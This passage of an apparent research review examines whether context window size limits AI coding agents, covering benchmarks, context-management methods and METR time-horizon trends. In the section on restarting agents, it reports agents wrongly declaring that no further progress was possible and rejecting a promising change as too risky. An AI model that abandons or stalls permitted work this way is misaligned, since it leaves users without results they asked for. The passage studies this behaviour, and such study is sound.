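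As a control, the agents attempted each case both with and without a list of these functions. Without the list, the prompt did not get longer as the number of functions rose, but Codex's success rate still fell from 80% to 48%. In a larger sample of 900 cases, adding the list to the prompt raised all six agents' success rates by 2 to 5 points. Most of the decline probably comes from the problems getting harder, because an agent has to set up more of the program's state before the bug shows. Length may still have had some effect, since the agents chose which files to read and may have read more in the long cases.

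Qi and colleagues also made the task harder by rewriting the code around the bugs to be more convoluted, while checking that each bug remained. Codex's success rate fell from 80% with one rewrite to 59% with ten. Convoluted code can therefore lower the success rate nearly as much as going from short to long execution contexts.

### Testing the same task at several lengths

To separate the effect of input length from that of task difficulty, a researcher has to give the model the same tasks at every length. Jarmak describes how to do this for coding agents. Each task starts from a fixed version of the code base and a known set of files sufficient to solve it. In the shortest condition, the agent receives only those files. In the longer ones, the researcher adds material that a real session would contain, such as neighbouring files, test output and earlier discussion. The model, settings, tools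 and permissions stay the same.

Suppose a model fixes 29 of 100 bugs with the short input and 15 of the same 100 with the long one. It might fix 12 bugs at both lengths, 17 only with the short input and 3 only with the long one. Since the bugs are the same at both lengths, harder bugs can't explain the net loss of 14. The extra files may have helped with the 3 bugs fixed only with the long input, or the model may have been lucky. Jarmak therefore calls for repeated runs at each length, because a single run can't show whether a difference comes from length or from ordinary variation.

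A researcher could fairly easily turn LongCodeBench into a paired test. Its prompts already combine the necessary files with random ones, so the researcher could keep the bug and add more random files. Du and colleagues used the same problems at every length, but they padded them with essays and blank spaces, which hardly resemble a programming session. Real files may distract a model more, because they contain functions with similar names and an outdated file can contradict the current one.

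Even a paired test can mislead if the harness cuts a long message without warning, because the model then appears to have overlooked the missing part. Jarmak therefore advises keeping the exact prompt and a record of everything the harness left out. She also recommends measuring separately whether the agent found the right evidence and whether its change was correct. The share of evidence found may level off while the share of correct changes is already falling, so someone who looked only at the first would put too much in the context window. The measurement also has to cover the whole session, since a prompt that starts well below the limit can exceed it after a few searches and test logs.

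Long sessions can also go wrong because of the order in which information arrives. Jarmak cites a 2025 study by Laban and colleagues that simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. Performance was 39% lower on average when the models received their instructions over several turns instead of all at once. The models made assumptions early and often failed to recover when later turns supplied the missing requirements.

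These conversations did not involve agents that run tools and edit files, so the 39% figure may not carry over to coding. Test results could correct some of an agent's wrong assumptions, but half-finished code could reinforce others. Still, the study suggests that an early misunderstanding could be another reason agents get worse late in a session. If so, a fresh session with a corrected task description may help, whereas a larger window would only preserve the misunderstanding for longer.

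### How far the older declines still hold

Most of these results come from models released in 2024 or early 2025, several generations behind the leading models of late 2026, so a limit such as 32,000 tokens is a poor estimate of what a current model can use. In LongCodeBench, Gemini 1.5 Pro fixed at most 6% of the bugs at any length, while the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed more than 20% at every length up to 256,000 tokens. GPT-4.1, however, fixed fewer bugs than the older GPT-4o.

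The GraphWalks scores of Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6 Astra also suggest that models can now reason over a wider range of input lengths. At least on this test, the best models can handle inputs many times longer than those on which earlier models failed.

These scores do not show that context rot has disappeared. Measuring a loss from length would require comparing them with the same models' scores on equivalent short inputs. GPT-6 Astra may have lost points because the inputs were long or because the questions were hard. GraphWalks also does not test programming, and LongCodeBench showed that a model can keep answering questions well at lengths where its ability to fix bugs has already declined. WitnessGym tests coding, with a much newer model than the other studies, but its main comparison is better evidence about difficulty than about length.

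These experiments therefore give only limited support to the claim that context limits are a bottleneck. Older models lost accuracy on long inputs, and current ones may still do so on difficult code. But this happens with inputs that already fit in the context window, so a larger window would not fix it and could lead a harness to load more than the model can use. Better training on long inputs and more careful file selection would address the problem directly.

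## Experiments on coding agents with different windows and memory

A coding agent has more ways to cope with a long record than a model answering one long prompt, because its harness can shorten the record or start afresh. A small window may therefore limit an agent less than its size suggests. Researchers can test directly whether context limits hold agents back by changing only the size of an agent's window.

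### One agent with four window sizes

In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this test with four open models. Three are from Nvidia's Nemotron-3 family and have 30, 120 and 550 billion weights. The fourth, Mistral-Medium-3.5, has 128 billion. The researchers capped the window at 32,000, 64,000, 96,000 or 128,000 tokens and gave the agent two sets of tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, and a solution counts only if it passes the tests. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that the agent does by typing commands. A run could take up to 300 steps.

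At each window size, the researchers compared five ways of handling the growing record. The simplest does nothing, so a run fails once its record outgrows the window. Masking replaces bulky old tool output, such as a test log, with a short placeholder. A variant also saves the original output to disk and gives the agent a tool for reading it back. Summarising has the model condense the oldest part of the record. The combined method masks and saves old output once the record reaches 60% of the usable window, then summarises if the record still exceeds 85%. All methods keep the task description and the most recent turns word for word.

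The table gives the share of SWE-bench tasks solved, in per cent, with no management and with the combined method.

| Model | Management | 32,000 | 64,000 | 96,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | none | 9.4 | 20.8 | 24.0 | 24.8 |
| Nemotron-3 30B | combined | 21.2 | 25.8 | 24.8 | 25.2 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | none | 11.4 | 34.0 | 39.6 | 40.2 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | combined | 42.2 | 41.8 | 43.4 | 44.0 |
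| Nemotron-3 550B | none | 6.4 | 29.4 | 51.0 | 59.8 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | combined | 55.6 | 63.4 | 66.8 | 65.8 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | none | 12.6 | 52.8 | 66.2 | 67.4 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | combined | 63.8 | 66.0 | 68.6 | 68.6 |

Window size matters a great deal when the record isn't managed. Mistral then solved 67.4% of the tasks with a 128,000-token window and only 12.6% with a 32,000-token one. With the combined method, the same reduction lowered its score by 4.8 points. Managing the record raised scores by an average of 35.7 points at 32,000 tokens, 15.9 at 64,000, 5.5 at 96,000 and 2.7 at 128,000, across all four models and all four kinds of management.

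The unmanaged agents failed mainly because they ran out of context. They ran out on 78.7% of the SWE-bench tasks with a 32,000-token window, usually while still looking for the faulty code, and on 8.7% with a 128,000-token window. The managed agents did not run out at any window size.

A hard context limit stops an agent that has no way around it, but fairly simple software recovers most of the lost performance. With the combined method, doubling the window from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens changed the four models' scores by between −0.6 and +2.6 points, or at most 13 of the 500 tasks.

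The effect also depended on the model. How large a window an agent needs seems to depend on how it works as well as how capable it is. With an unmanaged window of 32,000 tokens, the largest Nemotron did worse than the smallest. It takes more steps, with a median of 70 to 74 turns per task at 128,000 tokens compared with about 40 for the smallest, so it probably fills a small window sooner. With the combined method, it also gained the most from a larger window. Its score rose by 11.2 points between 32,000 and 96,000 tokens, then fell by one point at 128,000. Mistral scored higher than the largest Nemotron at every window size, but it took fewer steps and gained less than half as much.

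Context management occasionally lowered scores. At 128,000 tokens, the smallest Nemotron solved 23.6% of the SWE-bench tasks with summarising alone and 24.8% with no management, a difference of six tasks. On Terminal-Bench, masking reduced the number of tasks the middle model solved from 23 to 20. None of these losses was statistically significant, and each task was run only once, so any harm on tasks of this length is too small for the study to detect.

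The results on Terminal-Bench were less regular. With the combined method, the largest Nemotron solved 29 of the 89 tasks at 32,000 tokens and 40 at each larger size. Mistral solved 38 at 32,000 and 33 at 128,000, a drop that may well be due to chance.

Other parts of the harness could matter more than the window. When Fan and colleagues removed the smallest model's tool for keeping a written plan, its SWE-bench score fell from 25.2% to 13.6%. When they replaced Mistral's file and search tools with a plain command line, its score fell from 68.6% to 45.4%. The same change raised the largest Nemotron's score to 69.4% at less than half the cost. Anyone comparing two coding products could easily attribute such differences to context windows.

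The study's main weakness is that it stops at 128,000 tokens, where over 90% of the unmanaged SWE-bench runs already fit. It doesn't show how much a million-token window would help on a task that takes several million tokens of reading and testing. For single bug fixes, though, the evidence against the bottleneck claim is strong. The tested models gained almost nothing from the last doubling of the window, and the leading models' windows are about eight times as large as the largest one tested.

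### Comparing models with 200,000 and a million tokens

*LoCoBench-Agent* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested larger windows, but with a much weaker design. It gave six commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8,000 scenarios in ten programming languages. The scenarios included finding bugs, adding features and reorganising code across several files. An agent began with the project's introductory file and a list of file names, then had up to 50 turns to explore and edit the code with eight tools.

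Average "comprehension" scores stayed between 0.71 and 0.75 at all four difficulty levels, from the easiest projects to those with a stated length of 500,000 to a million tokens. Models with million-token windows did not significantly outperform those with 200,000-token windows. Qiu and colleagues conclude that how well a model handles context matters more than how much it can hold.

That may be true, but the benchmark was unlikely to detect a benefit from a larger window. The median project has 5,800 lines of code, or about 58,000 tokens at ten tokens a line, and fits easily in the smallest window tested. The largest has 41,000 lines, or about 410,000 tokens, which is hard to reconcile with the stated lengths. The harness also started compressing inactive files once the window was 40% full, and the agents looked up code as needed. An agent with a million tokens available would rarely have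 needed them. Window size also varied only between models, so a better model with a smaller window could hide any benefit of a larger one.

The scoring is a bigger problem, because none of the nine measures is the share of solutions that pass their tests. "Execution success rate", for example, multiplies the share of the available tools that an agent used by the share of its tool calls that worked. An agent that fixes a bug using three of the eight tools, with no failed calls, scores 0.375, while one that uses all eight with no failed calls but leaves the bug in place scores 1. Rescaling also halves any difference between models on the four efficiency measures.

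One measure that seems relevant to memory checks whether an agent stays on topic and refers correctly to files, functions and variables from earlier turns. All six models did poorly on it, scoring only 0.32 to 0.37, and those with 128,000-token windows scored higher than those with million-token windows. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low scores to the design of current models. But the harness summarised older turns throughout, so it may have removed the names that the agents then failed to recall.

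### Masking old output or summarising it

Masking and summarising both free space in the window but lose different information. Suppose an agent opened a 600-line invoice file early in its search for the double tax charge. Masking removes the 600 lines but keeps the command that opened the file and the agent's remarks about it. Summarising replaces that whole stretch of the session with a few sentences and requires an extra request to the model.

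Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, compared masking with summarising on SWE-bench Verified, using five model configurations. Masking cost half as much as keeping the full history, and it solved as many tasks as summarising, sometimes slightly more. A hybrid of the two cost 7% less than masking and 11% less than summarising.

The harness study's accuracy results support this. With 32,000 tokens of context, its four models solved on average about 45% of the SWE-bench tasks with masking alone and 46% with summarising alone. But summarising was 7 percentage points better than masking for the largest Nemotron and 3.4 points worse for the mid-sized one.

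The two studies differ on cost. At 32,000 tokens, masking cost $2.57 per task for the largest Nemotron, while summarising cost $1.25. The timing of the masking may explain the difference between the studies. Fan and colleagues' masking starts only when the window is 85% full, so the agent keeps resending a nearly full record. Lindenbauer and colleagues keep only recent output in view. The combined method, which masks early and summarises only if it must, had the lowest average cost in the harness study at every window size.

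An agent can lose much of what it has read and still finish the task because the invoice file is still on disk. The agent can open it again and will see the current version instead of an outdated one. This probably also explains why the tool for reading back masked output didn't help. In more than half of the settings that offered the tool, no agent used it. Masking with the tool beat masking without it in 15 comparisons, lost in 14 and tied in three.

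### Searching a complete log

Some information exists only in the agent's history, such as a requirement the user mentioned in passing or a test failure the agent can't reproduce. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) describes GrepMem, a simple way to keep such details.

The harness copies every message and tool result to a plain text file. When the window is nearly full, the model writes a summary, and the harness restarts it with the original task and that summary. From then on, the model can search the file for a word or pattern, as with the command grep. The search returns either the matching lines and the lines around them or just the number of matches.

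Yang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and a window of 32,768 tokens. They trained the model separately for each of five memory methods. In one test, it read between 33,000 and 968,000 tokens of records or service logs in portions before receiving any questions about them. With GrepMem, which uses a searchable file, it gave the exact value for 97.4% of the questions about records and answered 95.3% of those about logs correctly. With summaries alone, the figures were 13.9% and 6.6%. The searchable file therefore made up for the small window, which was about a thirtieth as long as the longest input, and used only 19% more tokens than summarising.

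Summaries tend to lose exact values, so this test suits GrepMem especially well. In another test, the researchers asked about recordings of other agents' work, and many questions concerned causes and changes that a summary can preserve. GrepMem scored 46.1% and summarising scored 45.2%, but GrepMem used more than twice as many tokens.

On a third task, the model had to research three questions in one session. After training, GrepMem, the agent with the log, beat the agent with only summaries by 46.9% to 38.1%. Part of that gap comes from the training, which raised GrepMem's score from 40.9% and lowered the other agent's from 45.2%.

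None of these tasks involved writing software. The log would preserve the reason an earlier fix failed, which compaction can lose, but the agent would have to guess which words to search for. If the note mentions "rounding" and the agent searches for "tax", it won't find the note. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of searching by pattern.

### Subagents and recursive calls

An agent can also leave some of the reading to a subagent, a separate run of a model that starts with an empty window. In the tax example, the main agent might have a subagent list every function that calculates tax. The subagent reads 150,000 tokens of code and returns twenty lines, which add a few hundred tokens to the main agent's record. Ten such subagents could read 1.5 million tokens for the main agent.

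The main agent then depends on what the subagents report. If a subagent finds that the checkout code rounds differently but leaves this out because its task didn't mention rounding, the main agent doesn't get that information. The loss resembles the one in compaction, except that the main agent never read the original text.

*Recursive Language Models* (2025) develops the idea into a general method for long inputs. Instead of putting the text in the window, the harness stores it as a variable in a running Python session. The model works through it as follows:

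1. The model receives the question and writes a short program to inspect part of the text.
2. The harness runs the program and returns only what it prints.
3. The model writes further programs, which can cut the text into pieces and send each piece to a new model call with its own question.
4. Those calls can divide their pieces again in the same way, and the results come back as variables.
5. The model combines the results into an answer.

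The harness has to trim what each program prints, or the main window would fill up. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) sets the limit at 20,000 characters per program, or about 5,000 tokens, so a window of 128,000 tokens could hold about 25 outputs of that length. But each program can start any number of model calls, so the amount of text the system can work through depends mainly on the budget.

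This suits questions that a model can answer piece by piece. To find every use of an old address format in five million tokens of code, a program could split the code into 100 pieces of 50,000 tokens, ask the same question about each and merge the lists. Finding out whether any two parts of the code rely on conflicting assumptions is harder, because the parts may be in different pieces. Checking every pair of pieces would take 4,950 model calls.

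In Du and colleagues' experiment, a fresh request with only the relevant facts helped a small model far more than it helped GPT-4o. Models that handle long inputs well would probably also benefit less from subagents, except when the text doesn't fit in the context window.

### How much code a task needs

All these methods select a small part of the available text, so it matters how small that part can be. *CONTEXTBENCH* (2026) had experienced programmers mark the code needed to resolve each of 1,136 difficult issues from 66 projects. They started from the real fix and traced the functions, classes and variables it depended on. GPT-5 then tried to write a fix from the marked code alone. If five attempts failed, new annotators marked the code again.

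The marked code averages about 460 lines in four files per issue. At ten tokens a line, that is 4,600 tokens, less than half a per cent of a million-token window. An agent has to read more than this to find the answer, because the programmers already knew it when they marked the code. Even so, these issues need very little code at once compared with what current models can take in.

Agents were not very good at finding that code. In a simple harness with only command-line tools, GPT-5 retrieved 61% of the lines marked as necessary, but only 30% of the lines it retrieved were marked. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more selective, with 53% of its retrieved lines marked, but it found only 31% of the necessary code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found nearly as much as GPT-5 and was more selective, though less so than Gemini. It also resolved the most issues, 53.0% compared with 47.2% for GPT-5 and 36.4% for Gemini.

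More elaborate search tools did not clearly improve retrieval. Four harnesses that were more complex than the simple one, all using GPT-5, mostly retrieved more irrelevant code. But three of them resolved slightly more issues, up to 51.2%, so the extra code can't have done much harm. Missing necessary code may be worse than reading irrelevant code, at least while the total stays small, and GPT-5 retrieved only about 700 lines per issue.

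The agents also failed to use some relevant code they had found. Before submitting a fix, each agent had to list the code it considered essential, and it often left out marked code it had viewed earlier. On the benchmark's measure of this loss, GPT-5 scored 0.18 and Devstral 2, a Mistral coding model, scored 0.44. A larger window would not help, because the code had already been in the window.

### Reusing earlier work

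Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested in *SWE Context Bench* whether a coding agent can benefit from records of its earlier work. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 300 issues and saved a full record of each attempt. Then they gave it 99 related issues from the same set of projects, varying its access to those records.

| What the agent received | Average length of the correct record | Issues resolved (of 99) |
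|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier work | – | 26 |
| All full records, to choose from | 25,634 tokens | 26 |
| The correct full record | 25,634 tokens | 27 |
| All summaries, to choose from | 217 tokens | 22 |
| The correct summary | 217 tokens | 34 |

The summaries of all the saved records averaged about 160 words. They helped the agent resolve eight more issues, while the full records helped it resolve only one more. The full records contained the same facts, so the rest of their text must have distracted the agent or made those facts harder to find.

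When the agent had to find the right summary or full record itself, it did no better than without one. It found the correct summary for only 36% of the issues and the correct full record for 18%. An irrelevant summary can be worse than none because it may suggest a plausible but wrong cause for the current bug.

With 99 issues, some of these differences could be chance. Zhu and colleagues also gave five agents the correct summaries for a larger set of 376 issues. All five improved, by between 1.1 and 5.3 points. Claude gained 3.7 points, compared with 8.1 on the smaller set. These gains are modest, especially since the same code change had resolved both the old and the new issue in at least 113 of the 376 cases, where a summary of the earlier attempt could nearly reveal the answer. But the researchers did not filter the earlier attempts for quality, so some summaries may describe failed fixes.

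Better search tools recovered part of the benefit. With Supermemory, the best memory product the researchers tested, agents resolved 30.3% of the 99 issues, about halfway between the results with no memory and with the correct summary. This result supports both the earlier reply that notes could replace much of an engineer's memory and the objection that agents are bad at picking the right note.

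### Starting again from the best solution

An agent's history can also hold it back when all of that history is relevant. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on four automatically scored problems. Two were programming puzzles, one was to make a program run in fewer steps on a simulated chip, and one was to improve a script that trains a small language model in five minutes. An agent proposed a solution, received a score, and tried again until it had spent $20 or $40.

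The researchers compared a single agent, four agents working separately, and a team of four that could see one another's solutions. Three times during each team run, the harness deleted every agent's session and every solution except the best one so far, then restarted all four agents from that solution. Each arrangement had the same total budget and ran three times per problem.

The team that forgot did best on all four problems. On average, it was 22% better than the single agent and 10% better than the four separate agents. Its largest gains were on the two puzzles, where its average score was 39% higher than the single agent's on one and 15% higher than the separate agents' on the other. On the training script, it was only about 2% better than either.

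These comparisons mix the effect of forgetting with that of teamwork. To separate the two, the researchers took agents that had stopped making progress on one of the puzzles and either continued their sessions or restarted them from their best solution without their earlier history. The single agent gained a further 1.6% by continuing and 4.5% by restarting. Restarting also cost about half as much ($3.44 instead of $6.66) because the agent no longer had to resend its long history. The team gained 1.4% by continuing and 9.2% by restarting, though the gain from restarting varied widely between runs. Forgetting therefore helped in this test, but by much less than 39%, and the test covered only one puzzle and one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

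As their sessions grew, the agents made smaller changes and reasoned less before each one, which may be why they got stuck. On the puzzle, the team's typical edit shrank from about 150 lines to 30 before the first restart. On the chip problem, the single agents ended 532 of 763 turns without proposing anything, nearly always after declaring that no further progress was possible. One of them declared 1,710 steps the practical limit but later got down to 1,644, and the best team reached 1,077.

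Another agent rejected a promising idea because of a mistake in its estimate. In a later turn it found the mistake and worked out much of what the change required, but still decided the change was too risky to try. The agent's own earlier reasoning seems to have discouraged it more than context rot did. The experiment can't fully separate the two explanations, because forgetting both shortens the history and removes its content. Adding unrelated text to the fresh sessions would show whether length alone causes the same caution.

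### When more context helps

A larger context window does no harm by itself, since a harness can leave the extra space empty, and it prevents the failures that Fan and colleagues saw in small unmanaged windows. But more context is not always better, because filling the window can make an agent slower, more expensive and, in some cases, less successful. The correct summary helped more than the full record, and a fresh start helped more than a long history of failed attempts.

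The old history is still worth keeping, though. GrepMem did well because it stored everything outside the window and retrieved only what the model requested. A coding harness could combine this with forgetting by starting a fresh session from the best version of the code and keeping the old record searchable. The model would then not be discouraged by its earlier failures, but it could still look up why a particular attempt had failed.

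Memory of earlier work matters more for ordinary software than for the problems Tan and colleagues chose. On those problems, the best solution so far contains most of the progress, and the automatic score exposes any change that makes it worse. A working code base doesn't record why the team rejected a simpler design or promised a customer that it would keep an old file format. An agent that forgot those reasons could undo one of these decisions, pass every test and have no sign that anything was wrong.

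## Task-length trends compared with window size

If context window size held coding agents back, their progress should have slowed when windows stopped growing. The best record for checking this comes from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Its figures go back to models from 2019.

### How METR measures task length

METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, measured in human working time. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The agent usually finishes these tasks much faster.

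*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One task that takes about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

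METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as a task's length. Researchers estimated the length of the others. Each model then attempted each task about eight times. From the results, METR fitted a curve for each model:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes if β is 1, but only 6 minutes if the curve is shallower and β is 0.6.

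### From seconds to hours

Most figures in the table come from the larger suite of 228 tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. The GPT-2 figure comes from the original suite.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | about 4 minutes | – |
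| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | – |

All but the last figure predate a correction that METR (2026) made in March, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

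Over the whole series to late 2025, the horizon doubled every 196 days, a growth rate of about 3.6-fold a year. For models since 2023 it doubled every 131 days, and for models since 2024 it doubled every 89 days, a growth rate of about 17-fold a year. The context windows of the leading models grew far less over the same period.

The suite is running out of tasks that are hard enough. No task is longer than 30 hours, and METR has human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Small changes in the choice of tasks now change the results a lot. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, although Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a warning that measurements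 above 16 hours are unreliable. That was still the latest entry in the page's log in August, and METR had announced no newer horizon in its *Notes* by 16 November 2026.

Even below 16 hours, the estimate for any one model is rough. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original suite were between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models advanced during 2025. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), says he has no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He is much more confident in the long-run trend because it spans several orders of magnitude.

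### Eighty times longer with the same window

Anthropic sold both Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4.5 with a window of 200,000 tokens. The horizon rose from about 4 minutes for the first to 320 for the second, an eighty-fold gain. Even if the March correction lowered Opus 4.5's figure by the full 20%, the gain would be 64-fold. Something other than window size must have kept Claude 3 Opus from doing tasks of an hour or more, and Anthropic improved it without selling a larger window.

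METR tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 with a 32,000-token window, and the November 2023 version had a 128,000-token window. Their horizons were 3.5 and 3.6 minutes on the newer suite, and 5.4 and 8.5 minutes on the original suite, where the intervals were wide and overlapped. Quadrupling the window therefore brought little or no gain, as expected if the models were failing on tasks too short to fill even the smaller window.

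The eighty-fold figure somewhat overstates the progress. Nguyen and Fithian found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Almost three of the 6.3 doublings between Claude 3 Opus and Opus 4.5 fall in the 2-to-30-minute range.

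The comparison also does not show what caused the gain. Opus 4.5 may make better use of the same 200,000 tokens. If so, context was still a limit, because of how well models used the window rather than how large it was.

Better harnesses probably explain little of the eighty-fold gain in time horizons. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran most models in the same harness. When METR later changed its testing software, horizons on the original tasks changed far less, with Opus 4.5's falling from 289 to 270 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rising from 122 to 164. METR also measured horizons with Claude Code and Codex in February 2026, and a commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says METR found no significant difference from its own harnesses.

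More reasoning at run time is a stronger candidate explanation for the gain. Opus 4.5 can reason at length before it acts, which Claude 3 Opus was not specially trained to do. This reasoning uses tokens, so the gain may have required a reasonably large window even though the window did not cause it. Training matters too, since Kwa notes that METR's tasks can be graded automatically, like the tasks developers use to train their models.

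### A half-life for AI agents

The way success falls with task length holds clues about why agents fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possible pattern. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, however far it has already got. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

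success rate = 2^(−t / h)

An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. This pattern would make sense if a long task were a chain of smaller ones and the agent seldom recovered from a mistake in any of them.

The model has no separate parameter for how steeply success falls with task length, so the 50% horizon determines the horizon at every other success rate. The success rate is 80% when t is 0.32h and 99% when t is about h/70. The agent with the one-hour horizon could do 19-minute tasks with 80% reliability, but only tasks of under a minute with 99% reliability.

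Ord's model predicts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon fairly well from its 50% horizon. METR first reported a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR reported 15. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that in March 2026 METR gave a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes for the original suite, and the model then predicts 18 minutes for the 80% horizon.

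For Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon of 289 minutes on the original suite predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured only 27 minutes.

Part of the gap comes from how METR fits its curve. The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately, and a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve. This raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. To demonstrate the effect, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had only improved, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The mistake that METR corrected in March had also flattened the curves.

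Errors in estimated task lengths have a similar effect. METR thinks that 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 20 minutes might really take over an hour. If a model fails that task, its measured success rate on short tasks falls.

METR found that other reasonable curves could lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon would be 188 minutes and its 80% horizon would be 54 minutes. Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of 60 minutes. The choice of curve could therefore account for nearly all of the gap, but only if both changes were at their maximum.

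The rest probably reflects differences between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR looked at its results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. If each attempt had an even chance of success, six attempts at a task would all end the same way only about 3% of the time. Most of these failures therefore depended on the particular task rather than on bad luck. A model that fails some short tasks every time and completes some long ones every time has a flatter curve than Ord's.

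### Whether agents get worse as they go on

An agent that is running out of usable context should become more likely to fail as a task goes on. Early evidence seemed to show the opposite. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter to Ord's model. The risk of failure is constant when this parameter is 1 and falls over time when it is below 1. Hamilton estimated values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. At 0.6, the curve gives Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, which is much closer to the measured 27 minutes than the 93 minutes given by Ord's model.

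This convinced Ord to drop the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Opus 4.5 still puzzled him, because its poor result at 80% had led him to expect a shape closer to the human one. Hamilton also found that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well.

But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent takes on 100 long tasks. On half of them it has a 50% chance of failing in each hour, and on the other half a 2% chance. In the first hour it fails 26% of the tasks. In the second hour it fails 18% of those that remain, and in the third 12%, because most of the hard ones are already gone. The overall failure rate falls even though the hourly risk for each task stays the same.

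*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the problem is general. Curves like METR's are compatible with a risk that rises within every task, so making them more precise can't settle the question.

Repeated attempts at the same task give more information about whether an agent's risk of failure rises as it works. If the risk is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a comparable two-hour task, since the agent has to get through two hours either way. If the risk rises, succeeding twice at the one-hour task is more likely, because neither attempt reaches the second hour, when failure is more likely. Zhao found this pattern for the five leading models in METR's original data. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times.

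This is weak evidence that agents get worse as a task goes on. That inference assumes that a long task is like a short one continued, and METR never tested the same task at two lengths. Zhao adds that the pattern could also arise if human time is only a loose measure of difficulty.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An agent could get worse because of its own earlier mistakes rather than because it is running out of context. In that case, a larger window would only keep those mistakes in context.

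A falling error rate could in principle explain the whole trend in time horizons. If a task consists of equal steps and any error ruins it, an agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. In Ord's model, cutting the failure rate per minute of human work from 16% to 0.2% would raise the time horizon from 4 minutes to 320, even if the context window stayed the same size.

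Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how errors build up in a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But the best of the small open models, Qwen3-32B, was less than 50% likely to get through 15 turns without a mistake. Fifteen words and totals take up very little text, so the model was far from its context limit.

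Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the exchange went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with their own and varied how many were wrong. If all the earlier answers were correct, any loss of accuracy at turn 100 had to come from the longer input. Any further loss as they added wrong answers would be due to the mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues found both effects. With a correct history, the small models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while very large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 remained almost perfect. Wrong answers in the history lowered accuracy further, including in the very large models. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because a model trained to predict likely text tends to follow a history full of errors with more errors.

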